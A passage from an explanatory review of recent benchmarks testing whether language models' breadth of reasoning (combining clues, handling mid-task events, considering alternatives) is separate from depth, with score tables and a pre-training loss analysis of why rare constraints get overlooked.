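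Writing a brief reason before answering raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. Telling models to review the remaining evidence helped much less. Across four sets of problems, it improved accuracy on the unchanged answers by an average of 3.2 percentage points in the five models that Park and colleagues retested.

*MuSeToM* (2026) gives a more everyday example of overreaction, though it concerns someone else's belief. Noor thinks a pitcher contains oat milk. A nearby label is about the right subject but has no connection with the pitcher, so it is no evidence of what the pitcher contains. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, still predicted that Noor would stop believing the pitcher contained oat milk.

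### Surprises on video

*Black Swan* (2024) tests reasoning about unexpected events with 1,655 short YouTube clips of accidents, pranks and other mishaps. The researchers cut each clip into the lead-up, the surprise and the aftermath. In the Detective task, a model sees only the lead-up and the aftermath, then either picks the best of three explanations for what happened in between or judges whether somebody's earlier guess still holds. In the Reporter task, it sees the whole clip and answers similar questions.

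| | Detective: multiple choice | Detective: yes/no | Reporter: multiple choice | Reporter: yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 90.0% | 85.3% | 95.3% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.1% | 62.4% | 79.3% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.7% | 63.2% | 71.0% | 52.9% |

The last column suggests that much of the difficulty is in perceiving the event. The clip shows all of it, leaving little to infer, yet GPT-4o did only 10 points better than a coin toss. In one clip, a man swings a pillow at a Christmas tree and sends ornaments flying towards a woman. Models wrongly accepted a description in which the man hits her.

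The researchers also measured how much a model would gain from better perception. On 150 Detective questions, the open model LLaVA-Video scored 58.6% from the video alone. Adding human descriptions of the lead-up and the aftermath raised this to 65.0%, and adding a human comparison of the two raised it to 68.6%. A future model could make the same gain by perceiving the video better, without any broader reasoning. The remaining errors aren't necessarily reasoning failures either, because a written description can leave out the detail that matters.

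One of GPT-4o's errors looks like a failure to depart from the usual course of events. It assumed that a garbage truck would pick up the garbage, but the truck in the video had malfunctioned.

GPT-4o also did worse on the clips that people found least predictable, scoring 57.0% against 67.1% on the rest, but this drop is poor evidence about how well models work out what really happened. The researchers selected these clips because every explanation that the annotator had considered possible turned out to be wrong once the surprise was revealed. The Detective answers come from those same explanations, so on these clips a model scores a point for agreeing with a reasonable but false guess.

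The yes/no questions are about an annotator's guess, so they don't show whether a model would fail to revise its own conclusion. Overall accuracy also doesn't distinguish between accepting a guess that the video rules out and rejecting one that it supports. The test doesn't depend on speed. The scores are from 2024 models, so they are a weak guide to what video models can do in late 2026.

### Events that arrive in the middle of a task

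An agent is a model that acts through software tools, such as a calendar or an email account. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) put agents in a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, where messages arrive and circumstances change even if the agent does nothing. The clock runs while the agent is writing, so an event can happen in the middle of its reasoning. *ARE* (2025), which introduced the platform, contrasts this with VendingBench, an older test in which time advances only when the agent acts.

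The *Gaia2* tasks most relevant to sudden events are in a category called Adaptability. In an example from the slides, the user wants a call with Kaitlyn tomorrow at 9 and one with Adelaide on Friday at 8. Adelaide then cancels, and Kaitlyn moves her call to Friday at 9. The agent has to clear the outdated entries, schedule Kaitlyn's call for the new time and ask Adelaide for another time.

But the user's request already explains what to do if either person cancels or reschedules, and the software automatically alerts the agent to important events, so an agent can succeed without having thought of these possibilities on its own. The test mostly measures whether the agent follows a conditional instruction when the condition is met, and we can't tell from a low score whether it missed the alert or mishandled the change.

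In the original September 2025 runs, Claude 4 Sonnet with extended reasoning completed 42.1% of the Adaptability tasks, GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting completed 40.4%, and GPT-4o completed 6.2%. Froger and colleagues report that an average human annotator can solve every task, but more slowly than any of the models, partly because of a clumsy interface.

A separate category, Time, shows how much slowness matters. One task is to message some colleagues and order a cab if nobody replies within three minutes. GPT-5 on its high setting completed none of the Time tasks, but it completed 34.4% when Froger and colleagues stopped counting the time it spent generating text. Claude 4 Sonnet's score rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Only the clock was meant to change, so GPT-5 could work out what to do in about a third of the tasks but was too slow to do it. It failed the other two-thirds for some other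 reason.

*Gaia2* also includes irrelevant events, such as spam emails, in its Noise category. The same category includes random tool failures, so a low Noise score doesn't show that an agent revised its plan for no reason.

A June 2026 copy of Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* contains only entries from September 2025. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues at Apple, 2026) reports newer scores for Claude Sonnet 5 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The model completed 81.9% of the Execution tasks, which require long sequences of actions without surprises, 37.5% of the Adaptability tasks and 28.1% of the Time tasks. In 2025, Claude 4 Sonnet with extended reasoning completed 62.1%, 42.1% and 8.5%, respectively.

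At face value, Claude models became much better at carrying out plans and meeting deadlines in that period but no better at adapting. The comparison is rough because the software around the model also changed. The improvement on Time could come from faster responses, since the clock in *SCLATE* keeps running while the agent works.

Other benchmarks from 2026 vary the kind of disruption. According to *DynaWeave* (2026), for example, ToolMaze includes tool failures that produce no explicit error, so an agent has to detect them itself.

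*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle new information that comes without instructions. A main agent gives parts of a job to subagents, which are copies of the same model, and keeps working while they run. Their reports arrive one at a time. Some invalidate earlier work, while others are outdated or duplicates and should change nothing. In one of the 200 tasks, an old offer arrives after the agent has saved a new agreement to buy a cart's contents for $42, and the agent should leave the agreement unchanged.

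For each task, the researchers listed what the agent had to change, preserve, avoid and check again. The process score *P* is the average over the items that apply, and *Q* measures whether the final result is right. The overall score is:

100 × (*P* + *Q*) / 2

In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra worked late requirements into a research proposal and kept the original goals, but never properly checked the revision. It met two of three process requirements and its final proposal was correct, so it scored 100 × (2/3 + 1)/2, or 83.3.

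Such good runs were unusual. The nine agents' average scores ranged from 19.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 45.1 for Claude Sonnet 5, with Terra at 39.7. There's no human baseline, but Zeng and colleagues wrote a scripted solution for each event and ran the scripts from the points three agents had reached when the reports arrived. The scripts scored 96 to 99, so the requirements were achievable.

They also replayed what the same three agents would have done without seeing the report. These replays scored between 3.7 and 16.1, compared with 19.2 to 39.7 when the agents saw it, so the agents made some use of the report. The separate requirements can distinguish an agent that fails to make a needed change from one that changes work that was already sound, but they can't show whether an agent that changed nothing overlooked the report or read it and decided to carry on.

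Scores were lowest, averaging 8.6, when the report was a duplicate. This looks like a tendency to redo finished work, but the published averages also include zeros for agents that ended the task before the report arrived, which is a different mistake from misjudging a duplicate.

The timing of the reports made a modest difference. Agents completed 29.7% of the tasks when all the reports arrived together at the end of the subagents' work and 26.0% when the reports arrived one by one. All nine agents did worse when the reports arrived one by one, which would happen only about once in 512 times if each agent were equally likely to do better or worse. Most failures occurred in both conditions, so interruption explains only a small part of them.

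Zeng and colleagues then told three of the agents to rebuild their remaining plan after every report. Scores rose by 2.6 to 3.5 points, and the agents made 7.5% to 10.2% more calls to the model. The researchers didn't report whether the agents rebuilt their plans, so the small gain could mean that replanning doesn't help much or that the agents seldom did it.

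## Is breadth a separate ability from depth?

An agent that gets news partway through a task has to work out what the news changes, which takes breadth, and then carry out the revised plan without slips, which takes depth. A failure could come from either. Researchers who build breadth tests usually treat the two as separate abilities. Xie and colleagues call breadth "an orthogonal axis", and Chen and colleagues, who built Think360, also describe depth and width as orthogonal. The results from both benchmarks give little support to the literal reading of this claim, that a model's depth is no guide to its breadth.

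### What would show that they are separate

A model that scores well on a depth test and badly on a breadth test may simply have found the breadth questions harder. Com² has this problem: its Direct and Intervention chains are equally long, but the Intervention questions had stronger distractors and probably less reliable answers. Three other kinds of result would be more convincing:

- Accuracy changes when researchers vary breadth while holding depth and overall difficulty fixed, and the same is true the other way round.
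- Models rank differently on the two. If one model is better at long chains and another is better at combining clues, general ability can't explain both results.
- A change to a model, such as extra training, improves one and leaves the other alone.

Similar rankings wouldn't prove that breadth and depth are the same ability. Schoolchildren with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older. Similarly, larger and better-trained models tend to do better at most things.

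Showing that some tasks need breadth and others need depth is also not enough to establish that the two are separate abilities. *LongForge* (2026) reports how many pieces of evidence and how many steps the questions in seven training datasets require, and finds almost no correlation between the two. In the LongReward dataset, the median question needs ten pieces of evidence, yet 54.4% of the questions take a single step. A model could still use the same underlying ability to handle both demands.

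### Several clues, one word

Xie and colleagues released MPAR-Bench, which has 500 English and 500 Chinese items, in August 2026. They took the hidden words from public lists and had language models write new clues, each from a different angle. Another model removed synonyms, translations and repeated ideas, and a similarity filter discarded clues that were too close to or too far from the answer. The Chinese items also draw on idioms, the shapes of characters and internet memes.

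Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest scores, 86.8% in English and 72.2% in Chinese. An answer counts only if it matches the hidden word exactly, so a model can lose points for a reasonable guess. Two master's students checked a sample of 250 items and judged that 92.8% had a unique answer. If the other 7.2% reflects the rate among English items, such items could account for up to about half of Gemini's English errors. Xie and colleagues don't report human scores, so it's hard to say how far any model falls short of human performance.

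The benchmark also has no setting that changes only how much breadth a question requires. Adding clues doesn't do this, because each one rules out some wrong words and so makes the task easier. When Xie and colleagues gave ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro more clues, its accuracy rose, though by less each time.

They altered the clues in four other ways instead. Averaging the scores of seven models in thinking mode gives:

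| Change to the clues | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 64.6% |
| Shuffled order | 73.0% | 65.8% |
| More indirect clues | 66.1% | 51.4% |
| Misleading clues added | 53.6% | 60.9% |
| Some clues removed | 53.0% | 47.5% |

These changes test different things. When some clues are missing, several words may fit equally well, so a lower score may not reflect a failure of reasoning. Indirect clues require a model to find an idea that links the clue to the word, which adds a little depth. Misleading clues test whether a model can reject evidence, which the standard items don't require. Shuffling is the only change that leaves the problem intact, and it made little difference.

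Misleading clues lower scores by 22 points in English and by less than 4 in Chinese, so the size of the drop seems to depend on the particular clues as much as on the models. Each change also applies to a different quarter of the words, about 125 per language, and some quarters may be harder than others.

### What thinking mode adds

Five models took the test both with and without thinking mode:

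| Model | English, without | English, with | Chinese, without | Chinese, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 59.6% | 77.6% | 61.8% | 64.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.4% | 79.0% | 68.8% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 55.4% | 73.2% | 64.4% | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.4% | 69.8% | 60.6% | 61.2% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 59.8% | 71.4% | 64.2% | 64.6% |

Thinking mode raised breadth scores by an average of 14.9 points in English and 0.6 in Chinese. Xie and colleagues treat thinking mode as a source of depth and conclude that greater depth doesn't automatically bring robust breadth. The Chinese scores fit this modest conclusion. But if thinking mode mainly adds depth, then more depth raised English breadth scores by about 15 points, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that depth and breadth are orthogonal.

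Thinking mode may add breadth as well as depth. A model can use the extra text to list candidate words and check each against every clue, which is breadth by Xie and colleagues' definition. That would explain the English gains without linking breadth to depth. It would also mean that the flat Chinese scores aren't evidence that the two are independent, because switching on thinking mode wouldn't change depth alone.

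Memes the models have never seen and questions with two good answers may be holding the Chinese scores down, since extended reasoning can't resolve either. The models didn't all write less in Chinese. Qwen3-Max went from about 10,000 tokens per English item to 780 per Chinese item, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from about 1,470 to 1,730.

It would be clearer that extra text helps with depth if the gain grew with the number of steps. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found this in maths, where a Qwen model's score without written reasoning fell from 45.5% on the shallowest problems to 15.4% on the deepest, but stayed between 82% and 88% with it. MPAR-Bench doesn't measure depth, so its results can't be compared in this way.

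#### Losing more from a higher starting point

Xie and colleagues also asked whether thinking mode makes models less sensitive to altered clues. Subtracting the English score on altered items from the score on standard items gives the loss:

| Model | Altered, without | Altered, with | Loss without | Loss with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 44.2% | 66.6% | 15.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.8% | 63.4% | 14.6 | 15.6 |
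| Qwen3-Max | 44.8% | 56.8% | 10.6 | 16.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42.6% | 52.0% | 8.8 | 17.8 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 43.4% | 56.6% | 16.4 | 14.8 |

Thinking mode reduced the loss for GPT-5.2 and Seed 2.0 Pro and increased it for the other three models. DeepSeek-V3.2's loss doubled, from 8.8 points without thinking mode (51.4% to 42.6%) to 17.8 points with it (69.8% to 52.0%). The loss grew because the model's score on intact clues was higher with thinking mode, not because the model became more fragile. With thinking mode, it scored slightly higher on altered clues than it had on intact clues without it.

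All five models improved on the altered items, by 7.6 to 22.4 points. The improvement was smallest for misleading clues, averaging 8.3 points, compared with 12 to 16 for the other changes. This may mean extended reasoning is less useful for deciding which evidence to distrust, but the evidence is weak because there were only about 125 items per change.

#### When the right word appears and the answer is wrong

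Xie and colleagues describe a failure they call overthinking, in which a model reaches the right answer in its reasoning but then gives a different one. In one case the hidden word was "philosophy" and the model answered "Plato". To see how common this is, they searched the reasoning behind five models' wrong answers for the hidden word. In English, it appeared in the reasoning for 46% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's wrong answers and 62% of DeepSeek-V3.2's, with the other models in between. In Chinese, the range was 71% to 87%.

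They count all of these as answers that the model overrode, but a model can mention a word in its reasoning without ever settling on it. A model that lists twenty candidates will often include the right one and never favour it. A better test would be to cut off the reasoning just after the word appears and ask for an answer. The length of the reasoning isn't clear evidence of overthinking either. In English, only 37% to 52% of each model's wrong answers had longer reasoning than its average correct answer.

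The same figures suggest that some errors arise when a model chooses between possibilities it has already thought of. Qwen3-Max answered 326 of the 500 Chinese items correctly and mentioned the hidden word in about 152 of its 174 misses. It therefore thought of the word in about 96% of the items but chose it in only 65%. The 96% may be too high, because a short Chinese word can appear inside a longer one. GPT-5.4 seemed to have the opposite problem with diagnoses, as it was much better at recognising the right disease on a list than at naming it unprompted. Thinking of a possibility and choosing it may therefore be separate skills, and a single breadth score combines them.

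### Width and depth in the same solution

The 1,225 problems in Think360 include mazes, grid puzzles and competition maths, and each has an image. Chen and colleagues chose problems that require trial and error or the elimination of many cases. On the 740 problems they used for most of their tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of more than 30 models, with 46.0%. o3 came second with 42.3%, and GPT-4o scored 16.0%. These models date from 2025 or earlier.

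Chen and colleagues also tried to measure width and depth separately. GPT-4o divided each written solution into steps and arranged them as a tree, in which a step that depends on an earlier one is its child and alternative steps sit side by side. It then marked each step as correct or incorrect. The depth score is the share of correct steps along a path from the start of the tree to its deepest point, averaged over all the deepest paths:

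Depth = (1/|*P*|) × Σ (correct steps on path / all steps on path)

Here *P* is the set of deepest paths. The width score is the share of correct steps among the children of the same parent, averaged over the set *G* of all steps that have children:

Width = (1/|*G*|) × Σ (correct children / all children)

Both scores mostly measure how often a model's steps are correct, and neither counts how many alternatives the model explored. Suppose a solution has five steps in a single line and only the last is wrong. Its depth score is 4/5, or 80%. Four of the steps have a child, and three of those children are correct, so its width score is 3/4, or 75%. This solution explored no alternatives, yet its width score is far above the highest average that any model achieved, 53.6%. A model that tries two routes and makes a mistake on one gets only 50% for that pair.

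Unsurprisingly, then, the two scores rank models in much the same way. Across the 20 models for which Chen and colleagues published both, the rank correlation is 0.88, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Claude 4 Sonnet comes first on both. Chen and colleagues emphasise that accuracy correlates more strongly with width (0.92) than with depth (0.85), and conclude that exploring in parallel matters more on their benchmark. But that difference depends heavily on one model, Doubao-1.5-vision-pro, which scores high on width and low on depth. Without it, the correlations are 0.92 and 0.90.

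They also cite Llama 3.2 Vision, which scored 46.2% on depth, 28.6% on width and 7.1% on accuracy, as a sign that depth can't make up for a lack of width. But its depth score is the third lowest of the 20 models, so it had little depth to compensate with.

Counting the alternatives that models consider is more informative. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) describes how many opening moves models considered in a board game and how many moves ahead they looked. Models that considered more moves also tended to look further ahead, but models that considered many moves relative to how far they looked ahead tended to win more often. This is some evidence that breadth matters in its own right, though it concerns what models write down, which may differ from what they can do.

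### More steps or more paths?

The most direct way to separate breadth from depth is to generate problems in which researchers can adjust both. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepRD, a set of 2,220 such problems. A typical problem lists one-way connections between numbered points and asks for a route from one point to another. In another version, the same connections become statements such as "if someone is a cat, they are a mammal", and the model has to name the next step of a proof.

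The researchers vary two quantities. The number of branches, *B*, is how many connections leave the starting point. The lookahead, *L*, is how many rounds of searching outwards it takes to tell which of those connections to follow. If a traveller can leave by two roads and has to look ten junctions ahead to tell which one reaches the destination, *B* is 2 and *L* is 10. For a single road with no turnings, *L* is 1 however long the road is, because the traveller never has to choose.

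On an older set of route problems, o3-mini scored 99% and DeepSeek-R1 96%, but those problems had an average lookahead of less than two. DeepRD includes problems with lookaheads of up to 800. Reasoning models' accuracy on routes fell sharply at a lookahead of around 100 to 200, and sooner when there were more branches. Their accuracy on proofs fell at around 16 to 32. With two branches, some models still got about half of the proof questions right at much greater lookaheads, which is no better than guessing.

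Models do worse with more branches and with a longer lookahead, but DeepRD can't show that these are separate effects, because increasing either one also makes the problem bigger. A problem with *B* branches and a lookahead of *L* has at least 1 + *B* × *L* points. At a lookahead of 100, that means at least 201 points with two branches and 1,601 with sixteen, so a model facing more branches also has far more text to search. A fairer comparison would hold *B* × *L* fixed, for example by comparing two branches at a lookahead of 400 with eight branches at a lookahead of 100.

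Much of the difficulty seems to be finding the right line in a long list. Models failed on very long routes even when there were no branches, but did almost perfectly when the connections were listed in the order of travel. Rameshkumar and colleagues read the reasoning behind 20 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 wrongly reported that no route existed. In 15 it had overlooked a listed connection partway along the route, and in five it had missed a branch at the start. The missed branches look like failures of breadth, but they could also come from misreading the list.

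#### The same number of facts, arranged differently

*Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners* (Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert, 2025) came closer to isolating breadth. Its questions are about how regions relate, such as whether one touches, overlaps or lies inside another. A path of facts leads from the first region to the last, and often leaves more than one relation possible. In an invented example, one path shows that region A either touches or lies inside region Z, and another shows that it either lies inside or overlaps Z, so only "lies inside" fits both. This is breadth in the MPAR-Bench sense, since a model has to combine evidence from several sources.

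When each path had nine steps, o3-mini answered 90% of the questions correctly with one path, 48% with two and 30% with three. Guessing would score 12.5%. If each extra path only meant repeating the same nine-step task, accuracy would be about 81% (0.9<sup>2</sup>) with two paths and 73% (0.9<sup>3</sup>) with three. The scores are much lower, so repeated errors in single-path reasoning don't seem to explain the drop.

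The amount of text doesn't explain why o3-mini does worse on questions with two reasoning paths. A question with two five-step paths has at most ten facts, about as many as a question with a single nine-step path, and each of its paths is shorter. But o3-mini scored 68% on the two-path questions and 90% on the single-path ones. On similar questions about intervals of time, it scored 56% and 78%, the same 22-point gap. There were only 50 questions of each type, but a gap that large in both sets is unlikely to be due to chance.

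This is the best evidence that breadth adds a difficulty of its own, but the two-path questions may have harder steps as well as more paths. A single path must determine the answer by itself, so it probably leaves fewer possibilities open along the way. The result also comes from a model released in January 2025, and newer models may do much better.

#### When extra branches cost nothing

*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for GPT-5.4 on a task that it describes as latent planning, in which a model has to work out a route without writing down the steps. The map is a star, with several separate branches leading out from the centre. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0, GPT-5.4 scored:

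| Steps to the destination | 2 branches | 5 branches | 10 branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Performance fell sharply when the path grew from four steps to five, but not when the number of branches grew from two to ten. The shape of the map may explain this. Only one line connects the destination with the centre, so a model can trace it backwards and ignore the other branches, regardless of their number. Khalid and colleagues' questions don't allow this shortcut, because every path may contain evidence that the answer depends on. The number of branches is therefore a poor measure of how much breadth a problem needs.

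#### A habit that looks like a missing ability

A fixed habit of answering can also look like strong depth and weak breadth. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (November 2026), Islam, Ameen and Hamid tested 16 open models on chains of "if" statements, varying the length, the number of irrelevant rules and the presence of a contradiction one at a time. The seven models without extended reasoning all scored 100% on 128-step chains. But when a statement before or after a five-step chain contradicted one of its links, six of them scored 0% and the seventh scored 0.3%. These seven models seem to have excellent depth and almost no ability to notice a fact that contradicts the chain.

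But the correct answer to every question without a contradiction was "True", and the expected answer to every question with one was "Indeterminate". A program that always printed "True" would score 100% on the long chains and zero on the contradictions. Some of these models made mistakes when there were many irrelevant rules, so they weren't always answering "True", but the long-chain scores still don't prove that they can reason deeply.

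The zeros aren't clear proof of a missing ability either. Islam and colleagues never told the models to answer "Indeterminate" if the statements conflicted, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so "True" is defensible. The nine reasoning models gave the expected answer between 7.5% and 72.5% of the time. Adding chains whose conclusion was false or unsupported would show which models were following the steps.

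### Training one without the other

If breadth and depth are separate abilities, it should be possible to train them separately. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Length Scaling*, tried this with reward models, which judge which of two answers is better and help to train other models. They trained one version of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to compare answers on many criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and tone, which they called breadth. They trained a second to solve the problem before judging the answers, which they called depth. They trained a third on ordinary explanations.

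| | Matters of preference | Questions with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary explanations | 68.2% | 72.2% |
| Breadth | 69.3% | 70.2% |
| Depth | 65.9% | 72.8% |
| Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | 68.9% | 76.4% |
| Breadth, after reinforcement learning | 71.0% | 71.5% |
| Depth, after reinforcement learning | 71.0% | 77.7% |

The first three rows show the kind of crossover that would support separate abilities, although the differences are small. Breadth training helped with preferences and hurt on questions with a correct answer, and depth training did the reverse. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts, the depth version no longer did worse on preferences, where the two versions tied, and it was 6.2 points better on questions with a correct answer.

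Even the early crossover is weak evidence about the abilities that MPAR-Bench and Think360 try to measure. Checking an answer's tone as well as its accuracy is different from thinking of an unlikely cause or finding the word that fits five clues. The two groups of questions also differ in subject matter, and Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how much breadth or depth each one needs.

### One ability or several?

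The evidence supports a narrower claim than Xie and colleagues and Chen and colleagues make. A model that handles one long line of evidence well can still struggle to combine several, as o3-mini's results show, so a depth test can miss real weaknesses. But none of these studies shows convincingly that one model is better at depth and another at breadth. Where researchers scored both on the same solutions, the two rankings were largely the same.

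"Breadth" is also probably not a single ability. Extra paths made o3-mini's accuracy collapse when it had to combine them, but did not hurt GPT-5.4 when it could ignore them. Qwen3-Max usually came up with the hidden word but often failed to choose it. Com² and the car-wash question also require a model to abandon an answer that already looks right, which neither MPAR-Bench nor Think360 is designed to test. Training that improves one of these skills might leave the others unchanged.

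To test whether breadth is a separate ability, researchers would need to give the same models several breadth tests and several depth tests. If breadth is one ability, the breadth scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with the depth scores. This comparison isn't possible with the published results, because MPAR-Bench and Think360 have no models in common. MPAR-Bench and CORE-100, the set of minimal pairs about unstated constraints, share only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini does better on both, but two models are too few to establish a correlation.

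## Why does pre-training leave this weakness?

Breadth may be several abilities, but language models acquire most of their knowledge and habits by predicting text. During pre-training, the loss on each token is −ln(*q*), measured in nats, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 nats when *q* is 50% and 4.6 nats when *q* is 1%. Training adjusts the model to lower its average loss, so errors that add little to the average can persist for a long time.

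### What the average hides

Suppose an event follows a certain kind of passage with probability *p*, and the model gives it probability *q*. Even a perfect model has some loss, because nobody can predict text exactly. Having the wrong probability adds, on average:

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

If a model gives a 1% event a probability of 0.1%, the extra loss is 0.01 × ln(10) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999), or about 0.014 nats. If it gives a 50% event a probability of 40%, the extra loss is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6), or about 0.020 nats. Underestimating the rare event tenfold therefore adds less loss than underestimating the common one by a fifth. The tenfold error adds 2.3 nats when the rare event happens, but it happens in only 1 in 100 passages. In the other 99, the model's overconfidence slightly lowers its loss.

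The pressure to correct the mistake is weaker still. With two possible outcomes, training pushes the log-odds, on average, in proportion to the difference between *p* and *q*, which is 0.009 for the rare event and 0.1 for the common one. The push is 11 times weaker for the rare event, even though its log-odds are off by 2.3 and the common event's by only 0.4.

### Why rarity alone doesn't explain a wrong answer

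Pre-training still penalizes a model for ignoring evidence. The extra loss is zero only if *q* equals *p* in every context, and the context includes all the facts in a question. Power cuts are a rare cause of dead lamps, but in the dark street example a power cut was about 99% likely, so a perfect predictor would give it about 99%.

A model that gave it 10% would have an extra loss of 2.2 nats on that passage, over 100 times as much as either mistake above. Such a large error can persist through training only if the training text seldom contains such passages. If one in 10,000 passages about a dead lamp mentions a dark street (an invented figure), the error adds only about 0.0002 nats to the average loss over all the dead-lamp passages. Whether the error persists therefore depends on how rare the combination of facts is in text, which can differ from how rare the event is in life. Trips to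 the car wash are common, for example, but people have little reason to write about whether to walk there.

Human errors in the training text can be at most part of the explanation. A model that predicted the text perfectly would reproduce those errors, and Song and colleagues list them among the causes of biased reasoning in models. But most people got the car-wash question right, so a model that imitated them perfectly would favour "drive". Most of the models in Wunderlich's test never chose it.

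### A fact can count and still lose

A model can also take the decisive fact into account and still get the answer wrong. Suppose a salient cue adds 6 to the log-odds of the wrong option, and the constraint subtracts 4. The wrong option then has log-odds of +2, or a probability of e<sup>2</sup>/(1 + e<sup>2</sup>), which is 88%. These numbers are invented, but the distance curves for the car-wash question had roughly this form.

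The constraint cuts the odds in favor of the wrong option from about 400 to 1 to about 7 to 1, so the wrong option is still more likely. The constraint can outweigh only cues that add less than 4 to the wrong option's natural log-odds.

In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) use a similar sum, treating the log-ratio of two answers as a fixed prior plus the evidence in the prompt plus noise. To isolate the prior, they gave three small models random strings of letters and asked how many places along the alphabet a cipher had shifted each string. The strings contained no evidence for any answer, yet all three models favoured certain shifts. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured a single shift, possibly because Julius Caesar's well-known cipher used a shift of three. The experiment shows that models can have such priors, but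 it doesn't test whether evidence simply adds to them.

### Ciphers with unlikely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked for effects of next-word prediction in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One of their 11 tasks was to decode rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. The coded message completely determines the answer, so the answer's probability should be irrelevant. They took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones, and then shuffled the words to make an even less likely set. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

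In many of the errors, the models replaced an unlikely word with a more likely one. Given a coded sentence about building "a bridge of their owl", GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl". When a sentence contained one odd word like this, both models produced the more likely word more often than the right one.

McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes's rule. Suppose "own" is initially 10,000 times as likely as "owl" to end that sentence (the figures are invented). A perfect decoder would rule out "own", because the code spells "owl". But if a model assigns the code a probability only 1,000 times as high given "owl" as given "own", then "own" remains 10 times as likely. Any uncertainty about the decoding gives the prior some influence. The researchers claim only that models' behaviour resembles the result of this calculation, not that models carry it out.

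Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. GPT-4 decoded 76% of the ordinary sentences with a shift of three but only 2% with a shift of two, which is no harder to decode. It scored at least 50% on the three most common shifts and below 3% on all the others.

A comparison of sorting tasks makes it more likely that frequency caused such differences. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly in alphabetical order but 32% in reverse. Ascending and descending order are about equally common in text, and GPT-4 scored 82% when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

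An uncommon task and a low-prior answer can therefore each cause errors on its own. But the prompts told GPT-4 exactly what to do, so these errors show a bias towards likely text rather than a failure to think of a possibility. They are indirect evidence about pre-training, because both models had also been post-trained. McCoy and colleagues assume that pre-training has more influence because it lasts much longer.

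### How much of the effect remained

McCoy, Yao and colleagues extended the tests to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 in the journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (October 2024), and again found that probability mattered. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), they also tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It decoded 92% of the messages with the most likely answers and 47% of those with the least likely. Both scores are far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them is wider, at 45 percentage points compared with 38 for GPT-4.

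The effect of task frequency nearly disappeared in o1-preview. GPT-4 had formed acronyms correctly 76% of the time from the first letters of words and 3% from the second letters, while o1-preview scored 100% and 99.9%. Scores so close to 100% can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the other tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1-preview was again clearly better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also wrote far more reasoning for the rare versions of the acronym and cipher tasks, even when it got them right.

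Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, independently tested GPT-4o in December 2024. They used 25 texts made of real words and 25 made of nonsense words:

| Shift | Decoding, real words | Decoding, nonsense | Encoding, real words | Encoding, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 28% | 64% | 4% |
| 6 | 80% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 | 68% | 32% | 0% | 4% |

Encoding turns both real words and nonsense words into gibberish, so the probability of the answer can't explain the 60-point advantage of real words at a shift of three. Musawi and Lu suggest that GPT-4o had memorised the coded forms of ordinary words, which is plausible because a shift of three is Caesar's famous cipher. Memorisation is less convincing as an explanation for the decoding results at shifts of six and nine, because these are rare in text. The model probably did better on real words at those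 shifts because they are more likely answers, although nonsense words may also be harder to process.

*CipherBank*, a 2025 benchmark, reports that chat models often produced fluent but wrong text, while the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 followed the cipher's pattern more closely but made mistakes in the details.

These models are all more than a year and a half old, so the results don't show how strong the effect is in late 2026. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) is a newer but less direct test. It reports average accuracy of 96% on standard probability problems and 59% on counterintuitive ones, many of which require only elementary rules. But the two sets contain different problems, so the counterintuitive set may be harder for reasons other than how likely its answers seem.

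### Did the models never learn the fact?

The cipher results don't explain why a model would miss the constraint in the car-wash question. The model may never have learned the relevant fact, in which case nothing counteracts the cue.

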